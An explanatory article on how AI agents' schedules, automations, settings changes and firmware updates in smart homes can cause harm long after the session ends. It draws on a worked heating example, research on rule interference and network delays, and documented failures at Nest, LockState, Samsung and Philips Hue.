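# Delayed and persistent effects of schedules, automations and firmware changes made by AI agents

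## What can an AI agent leave running in a home or building?

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, meaning functions that other software makes available to it. In a home or an office building those tools can operate lights, locks, heating and ventilation. Many of the actions are over as soon as they happen: the agent sends "turn on the light" and the light comes on. Such an instruction is a one-shot command. Other actions leave something behind. An agent can save a timetable, write a rule that waits for an event, change a thermostat's settings or install new software on a device, and all of these keep having effects after the agent's session has ended. (A session is the period in which the agent is running and an observer can see its tool calls.)

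Central heating has run on time clocks for decades, and owners of connected devices have long written automations, which are stored instructions of the form "when this happens, and if this holds, do that". Home Assistant is a popular open-source program that runs on a small computer in the home and links devices from many makers. In June 2024 it first allowed language models from Google and OpenAI to operate those devices. According to Home Assistant's *AI agents for the smart home*, the built-in interface let the models control and query devices but not create automations. As of the end of 2026, several mainstream products turn a spoken sentence into a saved automation.

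### From a spoken request to a cold boiler

Suppose a user tells an agent in October, "don't heat the house when nobody is there". The example is invented, but the request is fairly ordinary, and Google suggests that users try "Save energy while I'm away" in its own app.

The model receives the request with a description of the tools it may call. *SAGE* (Rivkin, Hogan and colleagues, 2023) describes the loop that follows in an early home agent. The model names one tool and its arguments, ordinary software runs the tool, and the result goes into the next prompt. This repeats until the model ends the loop. For the heating request, the first calls would identify which phones or sensors show that someone is home and which thermostat controls the boiler.

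The agent also has to determine what kind of request it has received. *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes IoTGPT, a research agent that works on Samsung's SmartThings platform. Its model first classifies each instruction as a direct command, a question about a device, or a trigger-action rule. "Switch the heating off" would be a direct command, but adding "when nobody is there" would make it a rule.

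The agent writes a rule to switch the heating off if nobody has been home for two hours. It formats the rule for the platform and uses a tool call to send it to the rule engine, the software on the hub or in the maker's cloud that stores and runs automations. The rule engine saves the rule and returns a confirmation. The agent tells the user that everything is set up, and the session ends.

Once the agent has saved the rule, the rule engine collects the presence reports, counts the two hours and sends "off" to the thermostat, which then stops signalling the boiler for heat. None of these steps uses a language model. Similarly, in IoTGPT, direct commands run at once, while SmartThings installs the rules and runs them when their conditions hold. A rule therefore has one creation time, when the agent saves it, and any number of firing times, when it runs without the agent.

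Some automations use a language model each time they run. Home Assistant's 2024 post includes one that sends the details of each new song to a model and skips the song if the model classifies it as country music. Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations* describes a 2026 feature in which Google's Gemini model starts an automation when it recognizes an event on camera, such as breaking glass. In both cases a model judges the event, but the stored rule determines what happens next, and the model is not prompted to assess whether the rule still makes sense.

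The heating rule sets no lower temperature limit. "Off" removes the target temperature rather than lowering it to, say, 12 °C, so nothing in the rule restarts the boiler, however cold the rooms get. Some thermostats have frost protection that works even in "off" mode, but this example assumes one that does not. In October the missing limit hardly matters, and the rule does what the user asked for. How far the same house would cool in January depends on its insulation and the weather, neither of which came up in the conversation.

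### Four kinds of lasting change

A **schedule** is an automation triggered by a time, such as "every weekday at 7". A **timer** counts down once and then acts. A schedule can be stored on the device itself, as in a programmable thermostat, on the hub, or in the maker's cloud. A running timer is the most easily lost item on the list because it often exists only in working memory.

**Automations** are stored in the rule engine. Google divides them into starters, conditions and actions. Any one of several starters can trigger an automation, and the app checks the conditions each time. Home Assistant's *List of available actions* gives turning on a light, setting a thermostat and restarting the whole system as examples.

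**Configuration changes** alter the stored settings that control how a device behaves, and they last until someone changes the settings again. A typical example is a thermostat hold, which keeps the thermostat at one temperature and suspends the weekly program until the next programmed period or until somebody cancels it. In larger buildings, an operator's override on a ventilation or heating controller works in much the same way. A command that looks one-time can make a lasting change. If an agent sets the bedroom to 16 degrees with a single tool call and the thermostat treats it as a permanent hold, the bedroom may stay at 16 degrees all winter.

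**Firmware** is the software stored on a device to run its hardware. An agent can change it without writing code, by starting the installation of a manufacturer's update. Home Assistant has an action for installing updates, so an agent with access to every action could in principle use it. None of the 2026 accounts of these products describes an AI agent installing firmware on a household device.

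All four kinds remain after the agent's session ends. What else they survive depends mostly on where they are stored. This varies by manufacturer, so the table shows only the usual pattern.

| Change | Usual place | Reboot | Loss of internet | Factory reset of the device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | Device, hub or cloud | Stays | Runs if local; may fail if in the cloud | Gone if it sat on the device |
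| Running timer | Working memory of a speaker, hub or device | Often lost | Runs if local | Gone if it sat on the device |
| Automation | Hub or cloud rule engine | Stays, though a wait in progress may start again from zero | Runs if hub and devices are local; may fail if in the cloud | Stays, but may no longer find the device |
| Configuration, such as a hold | The device's permanent memory | Usually stays | Stays | Gone |
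| Firmware | The device's permanent memory | Stays | Stays | Usually stays: the reset clears settings, not the installed version |

If a house loses its connection after one rule switches the heating off and before another switches it back on, the house stays unheated. Google's *Create home automation scripts with AI* warns users that automations can depend on working internet, Wi-Fi and the services of both Google and the device makers, and tells them not to create any that could cause harm by failing to start or stop. The warning applies to automations in general, whoever wrote them.

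The heating example also involves two kinds of change. The rule is stored on the hub, and each time it runs, it changes a setting on the thermostat. The thermostat keeps that setting even if the hub then breaks down or the user deletes the rule, so it stays off until a person or another rule turns it on.

### What current products can create, and who approves it

Home Assistant is the best-documented case. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets AI apps call other programs' tools, and its guide *Model Context Protocol* gives step-by-step instructions for connecting Claude or ChatGPT. Unless the owner changes the settings, the app can use every set of tools, including one that can "perform any action". Claude asks the user before it uses a tool, but the user can choose to always allow that tool, and Claude can then make changes with it without anyone's approval.

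In June 2026 the journalist Dhruv Bhutani connected Claude to a personal Home Assistant setup to clean up years of abandoned devices and broken automations (Bhutani, 2026, *I let Claude audit my messy Home Assistant setup*). Claude's tools could switch devices on and off, adjust climate settings and handle timers, so they could already make two of the four kinds of lasting change.

Nijhof (2026) announced the latest Home Assistant release on December 2 in *2026.12*. The official tools now let an AI assistant add integrations, which connect new devices or services, and helpers, which are small stored building blocks that automations can use, according to Releasebot's *Home Assistant Release Notes* (2026). The wording for automations is narrower. The assistant can "understand" them, which suggests that it can read and explain them rather than write new ones.

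The forum thread *Brand New Claude.ai & ChatGPT integration (ha-mcp)* introduced an unofficial add-on as a way for a language model to modify automations, which the official server did not then allow. In one of the developer's examples, a user asks the agent to "Pause the evening music automation for 3 days". The agent disables the automation and adds a second one to turn it back on, so the pause ends on time only if the second automation works.

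SmartHomeScene, a review site, had Claude use the same add-on to write a rule for a hallway light. The rule turns the light on at 30 percent brightness when there is motion between sunset and midnight, and turns it off after two minutes without movement. Claude looked up the right sensor and light, checked whether a similar automation already existed, and created the new one directly in the running home. This took about 40 seconds. The only check before a rule takes effect may be the AI app's own request for permission to call a tool.

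At least one Google feature requires a person to approve an automation before it takes effect. With Help me create, in the Google Home app, a subscriber who is an adult with administrator rights describes an automation and Gemini generates it. The app then shows a short overview and lets the person edit every starter, condition and action. The automation takes effect only once the person has tapped "Continue" and "Save", and if it contains errors, the app will save it only as inactive. Subscribers can also create automations in conversation. Google's *Learn more about Ask Home* gives the example "Turn off all lights whenever we are away" but describes no separate review step. According to Google's *Try the new Gemini for Home voice assistant*, subscribers can create automations by voice through their speakers too.

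A user can set up a routine by telling Alexa what should happen and when. According to Amazon's *About Routines by Voice with Alexa+*, Alexa "creates and saves the routine in the Alexa app, then notifies you". The user can change or delete actions straight afterwards, but only once the routine exists. Amazon's *Ready to meet the new Alexa?* advertises this as a strength, with complex routines created from one spoken request and "no app needed". Amazon (2026) states that Alexa can also learn a customer's preferences and suggest routines itself, such as starting the coffee when the morning alarm goes off.

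Samsung's plans are less certain. In *Samsung is testing agentic SmartThings features to run smarter automations*, Mehta and AssembleDebug (2026) found text for an "Agentic Home" feature in the SmartThings app's code in November. Users would read, for example, that they use a device at the same hour every week and that an automation would save them the step. The text also mentions a connection to OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex, labeled as a test feature. The messages read as suggestions that a user could presumably decline, but Samsung has not released any of this and may never do so. The IoTGPT prototype shows that a language model can already install rules on Samsung's platform. Its users get one final review of the whole proposal before the commands go out.

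These products are all for homes. None of the help pages or reviews describes an AI agent that changes the controls of a commercial building.

How the October request was handled would depend on the user's product. Google's Help me create would show the rule on a screen and save it only after the user tapped "Save". Alexa would save it and then tell the user. Claude, with the add-on and a standing permission, could save it without asking. A review before saving is better at catching a wrong device or a misheard hour. It would probably not have caught the missing temperature limit, because the rule on the screen would have matched the request almost word for word.

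## How does a harmless-looking rule cause harm later?

The heating rule works on the day the agent saves it. A user who tested it by going out for an October afternoon would come home to a slightly cool house and find little else wrong. The harm comes later, when the weather or the household changes, when a second rule interferes, or when a device stays in the state the rule left it in.

Researchers have studied these mechanisms in rules that people and app developers wrote, but their studies document no cases involving a rule written by an AI agent. The mechanisms should also apply to agents' rules, because a rule engine runs a rule the same way whoever wrote it, though the error rates may differ.

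### The weather changes and the rule stays the same

Anyone who writes a rule takes some things for granted. In October, the user and the agent could both assume that an unheated house stays well above freezing, but by January that is no longer true.

A simple formula shows how much the season matters. An unheated house loses heat roughly in proportion to the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures, which gives

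T(t) = T_out + (T_0 − T_out)e^(−t/τ)

Here T_0 is the indoor temperature when the heating goes off, T_out is the outdoor temperature, and t is the number of hours since then. The time constant τ (tau) is the number of hours it takes for the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature to fall to about 37 percent of its original value. Good insulation and heavy walls make τ longer, so the house cools more slowly.

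Suppose the house starts at 20 °C, the temperature outside is −10 °C, and τ is 40 hours. Setting T(t) to zero gives e^(−t/40) = 10/30, so t = 40 × ln 3, or about 44 hours. If the last person leaves at six on Friday evening, the rule fires at eight, and the house reaches 0 °C at about four on Sunday afternoon. Water in the pipes can then start to freeze. Pipes in an outside wall or an unheated loft may reach 0 °C well before the living room does.

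In October, with 10 °C outside, the house would cool to about 13 °C over the same weekend. It would not fall below 10 °C however long the absence lasted.

The calculation treats the house as a single space at one temperature. It also assumes steady weather, closed windows and no warmth from sunshine or appliances. The 40 hours are an illustration and not a measurement, and the answer depends heavily on them:

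| Outdoor temperature | Hours to 0 °C if τ = 20 | if τ = 40 | if τ = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 °C | 32 | 64 | 129 |
| −10 °C | 22 | 44 | 88 |
| −20 °C | 14 | 28 | 55 |

The most important assumption is that "off" also disables the thermostat's frost protection. If the thermostat still turned the heating on at 5 °C, the house would get cold but the pipes probably wouldn't freeze.

The household can change, not only the weather. Say a grandmother comes to stay in January and her phone is not registered with the hub. When everybody else goes out, the presence reports show an empty house, and two hours later the heating goes off while she is still inside.

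A fixed duration can become unsuitable in much the same way. *TAPFixer* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a research tool of the same name that finds and repairs faulty home automations. The researchers tested it on a rule that opens a water valve for ten minutes when a sensor detects smoke. Ten minutes may be enough for the fire the rule's author had in mind, but a bigger fire might need fifteen, and the valve would close while it was still burning.

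### Two rules that work well alone

A home with an agent usually has other rules already. *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes* (Chi, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) sorts the ways one rule can disturb another into seven categories. In its scheme, interference occurs when the first rule's action affects the trigger, condition or action of the second. The examples in the table come from the paper, except the one for an enabled condition.

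| Category | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actuator race | One trigger starts both rules, both conditions hold, and the rules send opposite commands to the same device | When the TV turns on, one rule opens the window if it is above 30 °C and another closes it if it is raining |
| Goal conflict | The rules control different devices, but their effects work against each other | One rule turns on a heater, and another opens the window because the room is dark |
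| Covert triggering | The first rule's action triggers the second rule | A voice message turns on the TV before the user gets home, and the TV rule opens the window of an empty house |
| Self-disabling | The first rule's action triggers a second rule that reverses it | The air conditioner turns on, the power reading passes a limit, and another rule turns the air conditioner off |
| Loop | Each rule triggers the other, and they send opposite commands | Lights turn on below 30 lux and off above 50 lux, so they keep flashing |
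| Enabled condition | The first rule's action makes the second rule's condition true | A rule sets the home to "away", and from then on any movement sounds the alarm |
| Disabled condition | The first rule's action makes the second rule's condition false | A bedtime rule turns off a floor lamp, and a burglar alarm rule that depends on the lamp misses a break-in |

Some of these problems show up quickly, such as flashing lights, which can damage the devices and, as Chi and colleagues point out, cause seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy. Others need an unusual combination of circumstances. The two window rules conflict only if someone turns on the television during hot, rainy weather, so a household could have both for a long time without finding out. To test this race condition, the researchers wrote two small apps for Samsung's SmartThings platform and ran them together. Sometimes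 the switch only turned on, sometimes it only turned off, and sometimes it did both, in either order.

Interference with a condition is especially hard to notice, because nothing visible happens to the second rule when the first one acts. Suppose the house in the heating example did have a frost rule that sets the thermostat to 12 °C when the hallway falls below 8 °C, but only if the thermostat is in heating mode. The condition prevents the rule from overriding someone who has turned the heating off for the summer. The agent's rule then switches the thermostat off, and in the January example the hallway reaches 8 °C about 20 hours later. The frost rule triggers, but its condition fails because the thermostat is not in heating mode. The heating stays off, although both rules have worked as written.

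Rules can also form chains that nobody planned. *SAFECHAIN* (Hsu, Chiang and Hsiao, 2019) describes two public rules on the automation service IFTTT that each save energy. One puts the water heater into vacation mode when a Nest thermostat is set to "away", and the other turns off the lights when the water heater enters vacation mode. If a household used both, its lights would show anyone on the street that the house was empty. In another pair, one rule turned incoming emails into calendar events and the other sent recurring payments based on calendar events, so a stranger could have obtained money with a suitably worded email.

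Hsu and colleagues expect such chains to become harder to find as rules accumulate, particularly when different people wrote the rules at different times. One homeowner gave them data on 85 devices and nearly 70 rules. Seventy rules form 2,415 pairs, and each rule an agent adds to such a home creates about 70 more. To check the new pairs, the agent would have to read all the existing rules.

It is uncertain how often real homes contain harmful combinations of rules. In the TAPFixer study, Yu and colleagues assembled 110 groups of 15 to 30 published rules and checked each group against 53 safety requirements, such as keeping the heater off when nobody is home. The groups failed about 90 percent of these checks. This figure is probably a poor guide to ordinary households, because the researchers drew the rules at random, whereas a household picks rules that suit it and deletes those that annoy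 it. A group can also fail a check just because it has no rule to deal with a particular danger. And some interactions are deliberate, as when closing the garage door also locks the front door.

### Slow effects through temperature

A rule that turns on a lamp changes the brightness of the room at once, but temperature takes longer to change. In the TAPFixer paper, Yu and colleagues call such slow quantities "tardy" and treat two forms of interference through them as separate patterns.

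In tardy-channel trigger interference, one rule's action gradually changes a quantity, such as temperature, until it triggers a second rule. In one example, a room's heater turns on below 16 °C and off above 24 °C, and its window opens above 20 °C. The researchers estimate from earlier studies and their own measurements that a heater warms a room by 1 °C in 10 to 15 minutes, so the window opens 40 to 60 minutes after the room starts warming from 16 °C. If it is cold enough outside, the room then never reaches 24 °C and the heater keeps running, possibly with nobody at home, which the researchers consider a fire hazard. A five-minute test of the heater rule would not reveal this problem.

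Tardy-channel condition interference is less direct. The second rule has its own trigger, but the slow change affects whether the rule's condition holds when that trigger comes. Suppose an older rule turns on an electric heater in the study at ten every evening if the living room is below 17 °C. The family leaves at eight one morning and stays away overnight, so the agent's rule switches the central heating off at ten that morning. Twelve hours later, by the cooling formula, the October house is at 17.4 °C and the electric heater stays off. The January house is at 12.2 °C, so the electric heater comes on in an empty room.

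Both patterns depend on the building. An open window changes the room temperature by about 1 °C in 10 to 15 minutes in the TAPFixer estimates, while the closed-up January house at first loses 1 °C in 80 minutes. Yu and colleagues used ranges instead of single values because homes differ so much, and they warn that the estimates may become less accurate when the home environment changes.

Timers delay a rule's effects even when no physical process is slow. TAPFixer describes a rule that turns on an electric blanket once the user has been home for ten minutes, and another that turns it off when the user leaves. If the user comes home for only five minutes, the "off" command can come before the "on" command, and the blanket then heats an empty bed. In another example, a fan is supposed to run for 15 minutes when there is too much carbon dioxide in the air, but a separate rule runs the same fan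 for five minutes whenever somebody comes home. If the carbon dioxide rises shortly after an arrival, the five-minute timer can stop the fan while the air is still bad. In a third example, the user mistakenly attaches a ten-minute delay to the rule that turns the air conditioner on instead of the rule that turns it off. The "off" command then comes first, and the air conditioner stays on.

### Nothing switches the device back

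Some actions end by themselves, as when a coffee machine brews a pot and stops. But when a rule turns on a light or sets a thermostat, the result lasts until something else changes it. Huang and Cakmak call this a sustained action in *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming*. The user normally has to write a second rule to reverse it.

People often write a rule to turn something on but leave out the rule to turn it off again. In 2015 Huang and Cakmak asked 42 people online to write rules for a simulated smart home. In one task, the thermostat had to stay off as much as possible but be set to 72 °F (22 °C) whenever it was colder than 40 °F (4 °C) outside. Thirty-three participants wrote a rule to turn the heating up in cold weather but no rule to turn it off again, and only six wrote both. In a real home, the first cold day of autumn would have started the heating, and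 it would have stayed on until somebody noticed.

The participants may have thought the second rule was unnecessary. When the researchers showed them the rule "If it is snowing, then turn the thermostat to 75 degrees F", 15 of the 42 wrongly expected the thermostat to turn off when the snow stopped. For the rule "If the time is 6:00 pm, then turn the lights on", 39 correctly expected the lights to stay on. Snow lasts for a while, which seems to suggest that the heating will stop when it does, whereas 6:00 pm is a single moment.

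The agent's heating rule has the same gap in the other direction, because it turns the heating off but never on. In October, the user notices on the first evening, when they come home to cold radiators and ask the agent to fix it. The obvious fix is a second rule that switches the heating on when somebody arrives.

That makes the house comfortable again, but it may also make the January problem harder to spot, because the user now has a matching pair of rules that has worked every day for three months. The second rule runs only when someone arrives, and nobody arrives during a long absence. To protect the pipes, it would need a trigger that still occurs when the house is empty, such as a low indoor temperature. Checking that every "off" has a matching "on" is therefore useful but weak.

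### Reports that arrive late

A rule engine can track the state of a home only through the reports it receives. In the TAPFixer study, presence sensors sent updates every few seconds, but some temperature sensors took a dozen minutes between updates. That delay hardly matters for the unheated house in January, which cools by only about 0.15 °C in that time, but a room with a heater on can warm by a degree before the next reading arrives.

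Delays also cause trouble when some reports take longer to arrive than others. In 2022 Chi, Fu and colleagues described two forms of this problem in *Delay Wreaks Havoc on Your Smart Home*. Reports can arrive in the wrong order, or two platforms can hold different records of the same device because only one has received the latest report. In the researchers' survey of 85 smart homes, 62 percent used more than one platform, which makes such mismatches possible.

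One of their examples is a family leaving home. Pressing a button sets the house to "away" on two platforms. When the car leaves, a rule on the first platform closes the garage door. The closed door triggers a rule on the second platform, which locks the front door if the house is set to "away". If the second platform has not yet received the report of the button press, the front door stays unlocked. The rules themselves are fine, and the fault would not occur on a single platform with a single connection.

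Network delays are usually less than a second, and Chi and colleagues call the resulting problems "not severe". But when they deliberately delayed messages in two occupied apartments, with 55 devices and 36 rules between them, every pair of rules they targeted gave a wrong result. Doors stayed unlocked, lights flashed on and off, and in one case a security camera started about nine minutes after the door it was supposed to watch had unlocked. The researchers then recorded a normal week in both homes without interfering, and estimated from these records that an attacker would have succeeded in about 86 percent of the available opportunities.

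An attacker needs access to the home's network traffic to exploit this finding, so the reassuring half of the study is more relevant to someone worried about ordinary mistakes. The research has since moved beyond homes. *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure* (2026) examines smart meters and notes that nobody had analyzed the effect of such attacks on several thousand electricity consumers or producers at once.

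A small accidental delay can still matter if it combines with another weakness. For example, a family member might come home one hour and 59 minutes after the last person left, with a phone that takes two minutes to connect to the Wi-Fi. The rule turns the heating off at two hours, although someone is home, and the arrival report comes in a minute later. The original rule has no step to turn the heating back on, so the heating stays off until somebody notices, and the house could be cold all night. If the user has added the rule for arrivals, the late report switches the heating straight back on.

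### What people get wrong when they write rules

Much of the confusion over reversals comes from the difference between an event, which happens at a moment, such as the doorbell ringing, and a state, which lasts for a while, such as rain. "If" can introduce either, so users have to work out from the wording when the action will start and whether it will end.

Huang and Cakmak gave their 42 participants another task that depended on this distinction, which was to have the system email them on days when they got to work by nine o'clock. Half of them wrote "If I arrive at work and it turns 9:00 am", which combines two events. Such a rule runs only if both happen at the same instant, so it would almost never send the email, and never to someone who arrived early. Only 12 people wrote a rule that worked. In an earlier part of the research, 60 other people read a rule that combined ten o'clock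 with a ringing doorbell, and only about 7 percent said it would not run.

The participants were paid online workers programming somebody else's wishes, and hardly any had used an automation service, so people who automate their own homes may do better. In 2016 Nandi and Ernst examined 96 rules that real users had written for openHAB, an open-source automation platform. Their software identified the triggers each rule needed to behave correctly and found that 80 percent of the rules had too few. A rule that lacks a trigger can specify the right action and still fail to run when the situation changes. The 80 percent figure covers faults in the text of the rules and does not show how many of them caused a problem in somebody's home.

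People can misjudge what a rule will do even after reading it carefully. *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019) covers ten classes of mistakes involving control flow, timing and false expectations. In the study, 153 people read a series of finished rules, half of which contained a mistake, and predicted what the rules would do. For most of the ten classes, their predictions were less accurate when the mistake was present. This matters for products that ask users to approve an agent's rule before saving it, because users have to predict what the rule will do, and faulty rules tend to be harder to predict.

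The problem persists with newer interfaces. In *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible*, Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro (2025) list confusion about events among non-programmers' difficulties and look for wording that would help.

When an agent writes the rule, it still starts from the same kind of sentence. "Don't heat the house when nobody is there" describes a state, and most people would understand that the heating should come back on when somebody returns. In the example, the agent translated it into an event, the end of a two-hour wait, and a sustained action, "off". The rule was therefore missing the instruction to turn the heating back on even before the weather changed.

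## Why can a firmware change fail weeks after it is installed?

Owners can rarely read firmware before it is installed, whereas they can read an automation rule before saving it, even if they often misjudge what it will do. An agent that starts a manufacturer's update usually sees a version number and a line or two of release notes. Afterwards it can confirm that the device has restarted and reports the new version, but not that the device will still work in three weeks.

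Manufacturers' own updates and servers caused the failures described below, and no AI agent is known to have been involved. An agent that installs an update exposes the home to the same kinds of fault, and agents have also begun to write firmware.

### How an update gets onto a device

Products differ in the details, but a typical update over the internet has six steps.

1. The manufacturer's engineers build the firmware, which means that they compile the source code into an image, a single file for a particular model.
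2. They sign the image with a secret key. The device holds a matching public key and uses it to check that the image came from the manufacturer and that nobody has altered it.
3. The device downloads the image. Manufacturers often release updates in stages, so two identical thermostats on the same street can run different versions for weeks.
4. The device writes the image to flash memory, which keeps its contents without power. Many devices have room for two versions and leave the old one in place, while simpler ones overwrite it.
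5. The device reboots. A small program called the bootloader checks the signature and starts the new version. Some devices return to the old version automatically if this first start fails.
6. The new version converts the stored settings to its own format, a step called migration.

The signature shows who made the image but not whether the code works. Most other checks finish within minutes, so they catch an image that will not start but miss one that starts and fails later. Errors in migrating settings can be particularly hard to notice. Suppose a thermostat has frost protection set to 5 °C, and the new version converts that setting to "off". The heating works normally in October, and the mistake has no effect until the first hard frost when the house is empty.

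A manufacturer that finds a fault years later has to be able to rebuild the firmware. Partly for this reason, Electronic Design's *OTA Firmware Updates* (2026), an article contributed by the connected-device company Ayla Networks, recommends archiving the build environment.

### Faults that stay hidden at first

Some faults use up a reserve a little at a time. If a device starts with a reserve R, uses it at a rate u and replaces it at a lower rate s, it runs out after

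t = R / (u − s)

Some thermostats charge their batteries from the heating system's wires. As an illustration, if a thermostat's battery holds 500 milliamp-hours and an update makes the thermostat draw 1.5 milliamps more than the wires supply, the battery lasts 333 hours, or about two weeks. In a house where the wires supply slightly more current, the same update might never cause a problem.

A memory leak follows the same arithmetic with s equal to zero. The program reserves working memory for a task and never releases it. A device with 200,000 bytes free that loses five bytes a minute runs out after almost 28 days. Restarting it frees the memory, so engineers who restart their test devices every day may never see the fault. Owners who restart a frozen device may think they have fixed it, but it will run out of memory again in another four weeks.

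Firmware can fail weeks after it is installed because a counter overflows. Many small devices count the milliseconds since they started in a 32-bit number, which reaches its maximum of 4,294,967,295 after 49.7 days and then returns to zero. Suppose the firmware calculates when a heater should stop and then waits for the counter to reach that value. If the stopping time falls just before the reset and the firmware next checks just after it, the heater stays on because the counter appears to have another 49.7 days to go. Engineers can look for such errors without waiting seven weeks. Linux developers, for example, set one of the kernel's counters to overflow five minutes after the system starts.

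A device proves its identity to other systems with a certificate, which has an expiry date. In March 2025, second-generation Chromecasts and Chromecast Audio units, which play video and music sent from a phone, stopped working around the world. Cyber Security News attributed the failure to a certificate valid from 12 March 2015 to 9 March 2025. Google (2025) told owners not to factory-reset their devices, but many already had, and one complained that Google's troubleshooting guide had recommended it. Google declared the disruption over on 17 March for devices that owners had not reset. Devices that had been reset also needed a new version of the Google Home app, which reached all users on 20 March.

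Other faults are in code that rarely runs. Google's *Nest thermostat software update history* contains two likely examples, which everyday use probably would not have revealed. Version 4.3.6, released on 9 April 2015, fixed a "British Summer Time bug", 11 days after British clocks went forward. A release in February 2012 fixed a battery fault that affected some thermostats after a service outage.

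An update can also work as the manufacturer intended and still cause problems. In *Homematic IP*, Hesse (December 2026) described radiator thermostats that had worked well for years but now left rooms cold for up to an hour after someone had aired them. Hesse checked the batteries, valves, schedules and settings, then asked the manufacturer, which confirmed that a firmware update had changed how the thermostats regulate heat and said this was not a malfunction. This is a single account, but it shows how an old automation can stop suiting a home even though nobody has edited it. For example, a schedule that starts the heating half an hour before breakfast depends on how fast the radiators warm up, which an update can change.

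### The Nest thermostats that ran out of power

The best-documented delayed failure affected Nest thermostats in the winter of 2015–16. NDTV's *Nest Thermostat Glitch Leaves Users in the Cold* reprints a New York Times column by Nick Bilton, who found his Nest off at four in the morning. He had set it to 70 °F (21 °C), but his baby's room was at 64 °F (18 °C). Other owners reported the same problem as temperatures fell across much of the United States.

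Matt Rogers, Nest's co-founder and head of engineering, blamed thermostat failures on a bug in a December update that "didn't show up for about two weeks". In a statement reported in eWeek's *Nest Issues Update to Fix Thermostat Glitches* (2016), Nest described batteries that did not charge properly and thermostats that became slow or stopped controlling the heating, but did not explain the error in the code.

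The news reports disagree about the version. Nest's statement named 5.1.3, but HotHardware's *Nest Thermostats Knocked Offline During Dead of Winter Due to Software Bug* quotes the company as referring to "5.1.3 or later". IBTimes UK's *Nest not working* attributes the problem to a version 4.0 from December, which must be wrong because Google dates 4.0 to November 2013. The Register's *Nest thermostat owners out in the cold after software update cockup* says Nest sent out 5.1.3 in December, but Google's history dates its release to 17 November.

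These last two dates are compatible. Google warns that some updates take a few weeks to reach every thermostat, so many homes could have received the November release in December. The other candidate is 5.1.5, released on 10 December, but according to an older and fuller copy of Google's history, it at first went only to European thermostats and a limited number in the United States and Canada. Version 5.1.3 therefore fits the American complaints better. It also introduced a new model of how homes heat up and new heating-control algorithms, although nobody has publicly linked those to the batteries.

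The sources also disagree about which thermostats were affected. Higginbotham (2016), in *Nest, the Poster Child for the Smart Home, Is Having Relationship Issues*, wrote that the fault affected only second-generation thermostats, whereas 9to5Google's *Nest software bug shuts down smart thermostats for many customers* (2016) says it affected all three generations.

Nest repaired many thermostats over the internet. Google's version history lists 5.1.6 on 11 January and 5.1.7, for slow and unresponsive devices, on 21 January. But a thermostat with an empty battery cannot download an update. Engadget's *Software bug forced Nest thermostats offline* reports that affected owners could not fix the problem through the app and had to follow a nine-step procedure, which included taking the thermostat off the wall, charging it by USB for 15 minutes, putting it back, pressing a series of buttons and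 charging it again for at least an hour. Nest offered to send an electrician to owners who could not manage this.

Nest said it had fixed the issue for 99.5 percent of customers. Bilton's column applies that figure to all Nest customers, The Register to its thermostats, and Engadget only to the affected customers. Nest said only that the bug had affected a "small percentage" of users. If that was 2 percent, and 0.5 percent of all customers still had the fault, a quarter of the affected customers would have remained without a fix, compared with 0.5 percent of them under Engadget's reading.

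People who were away could not carry out the nine steps. One user, quoted by HotHardware, had moved out of a house and left the thermostat at 60 °F (16 °C), and later found every pipe and toilet frozen. The post is unverified, but it describes the same danger as the January house in the heating example. Even a perfect frost rule would not have helped, because a thermostat without power would not have passed the hub's "heat to 12 °C" request on to the boiler.

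A delay also makes the cause harder to find. In December 2015, a separate fault made Higginbotham's own Nest thermostat repeatedly raise the temperature at night from 68 to 76 °F (20 to 24 °C). Nest first blamed the link to a garage-door opener, but the opener's manufacturer confirmed that its product could not set the temperature. Nest then blamed a fitness tracker, and the overheating stopped after Higginbotham disconnected it. The company later acknowledged a server problem that made it hard to trace faults involving partners' products.

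### Updates that block their own repair

Some updates fail immediately but take a long time to repair. In August 2017, the American company LockState sent firmware for its 7000i smart lock to about 500 locks of an older model, the 6000i. The locks could then no longer reconnect to LockState's servers, "making a remote fix impossible", according to the company's letter to customers, reprinted in International Business Times' *LockState Accidentally Breaks 500 Smart Locks Often Used By Airbnb Hosts* (2017). Physical keys still worked, but hosts who relied on sending door codes to guests needed another way to let them in.

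CE Pro's *Failed Firmware Update Takes Down 500 LockState Smart Locks* (2017) confirms that the locks could no longer receive updates over the air. The faulty update had broken the connection LockState needed to correct it. Owners could send back part of the lock, which took five to seven days, or wait 14 to 18 days for a replacement. A signature check alone would not stop this kind of faulty update if the manufacturer signs the firmware for both models with the same key. The device also has to check that the image is for its own model.

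Samsung had a similar accident in September 2026. Refrigerators stopped cooling after an update through the SmartThings app, just before the Chuseok holiday, according to the South Korean outlet NewsTomato's *삼성냉장고 업데이트 후 작동 중단…추석 앞두고 ‘날벼락’* (2026). Owners unplugged them and switched off the circuit breaker, but neither helped. Samsung explained that the wrong update had reached some customers during a test. The company stopped the rollout (Simons, 2026, *Samsung accidentally freezes its smart fridges with a software update*), but some repair visits slipped into October, according to Morales (2026) in *Samsung's disastrous firmware update bricks refrigerators ahead of South Korean holiday*.

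A rare fault can take weeks to become public even when it disables a device immediately. An update for the Philips Hue Bridge Pro, a hub for smart lights, began rolling out on 4 June 2026. *Hue Bridge Pro users warn about smart home hub bricking bug* (McNeal, 2026) described owners' first reports on 29 June. The manufacturer said fewer than 100 hubs worldwide were disabled, and it released a corrected update in July (Rao, 2026, *There's finally a fix for this device-killing smart home glitch*). It also offered free replacements (Chen, 2026, *Philips offers free replacements after update bricked smart lighting hubs*).

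An agent could wait before installing updates, so that other people find the faults first. A month would have been enough for the Hue hub. The Nest would have needed about seven weeks, from the release in mid-November to the complaints in early January. Waiting also delays any security fixes in the update.

### Why the old version may be out of reach

Some devices won't reinstall an earlier firmware version, even to undo a bad update, because the earlier version may have a security flaw that has since been fixed. Suppose version 7 of a lock's firmware has a flaw that lets strangers open the door, and version 8 corrects it. The manufacturer's signature on version 7 is still valid, so if the lock accepted older versions, an attacker who can send it files could reinstall version 7 and use the flaw again.

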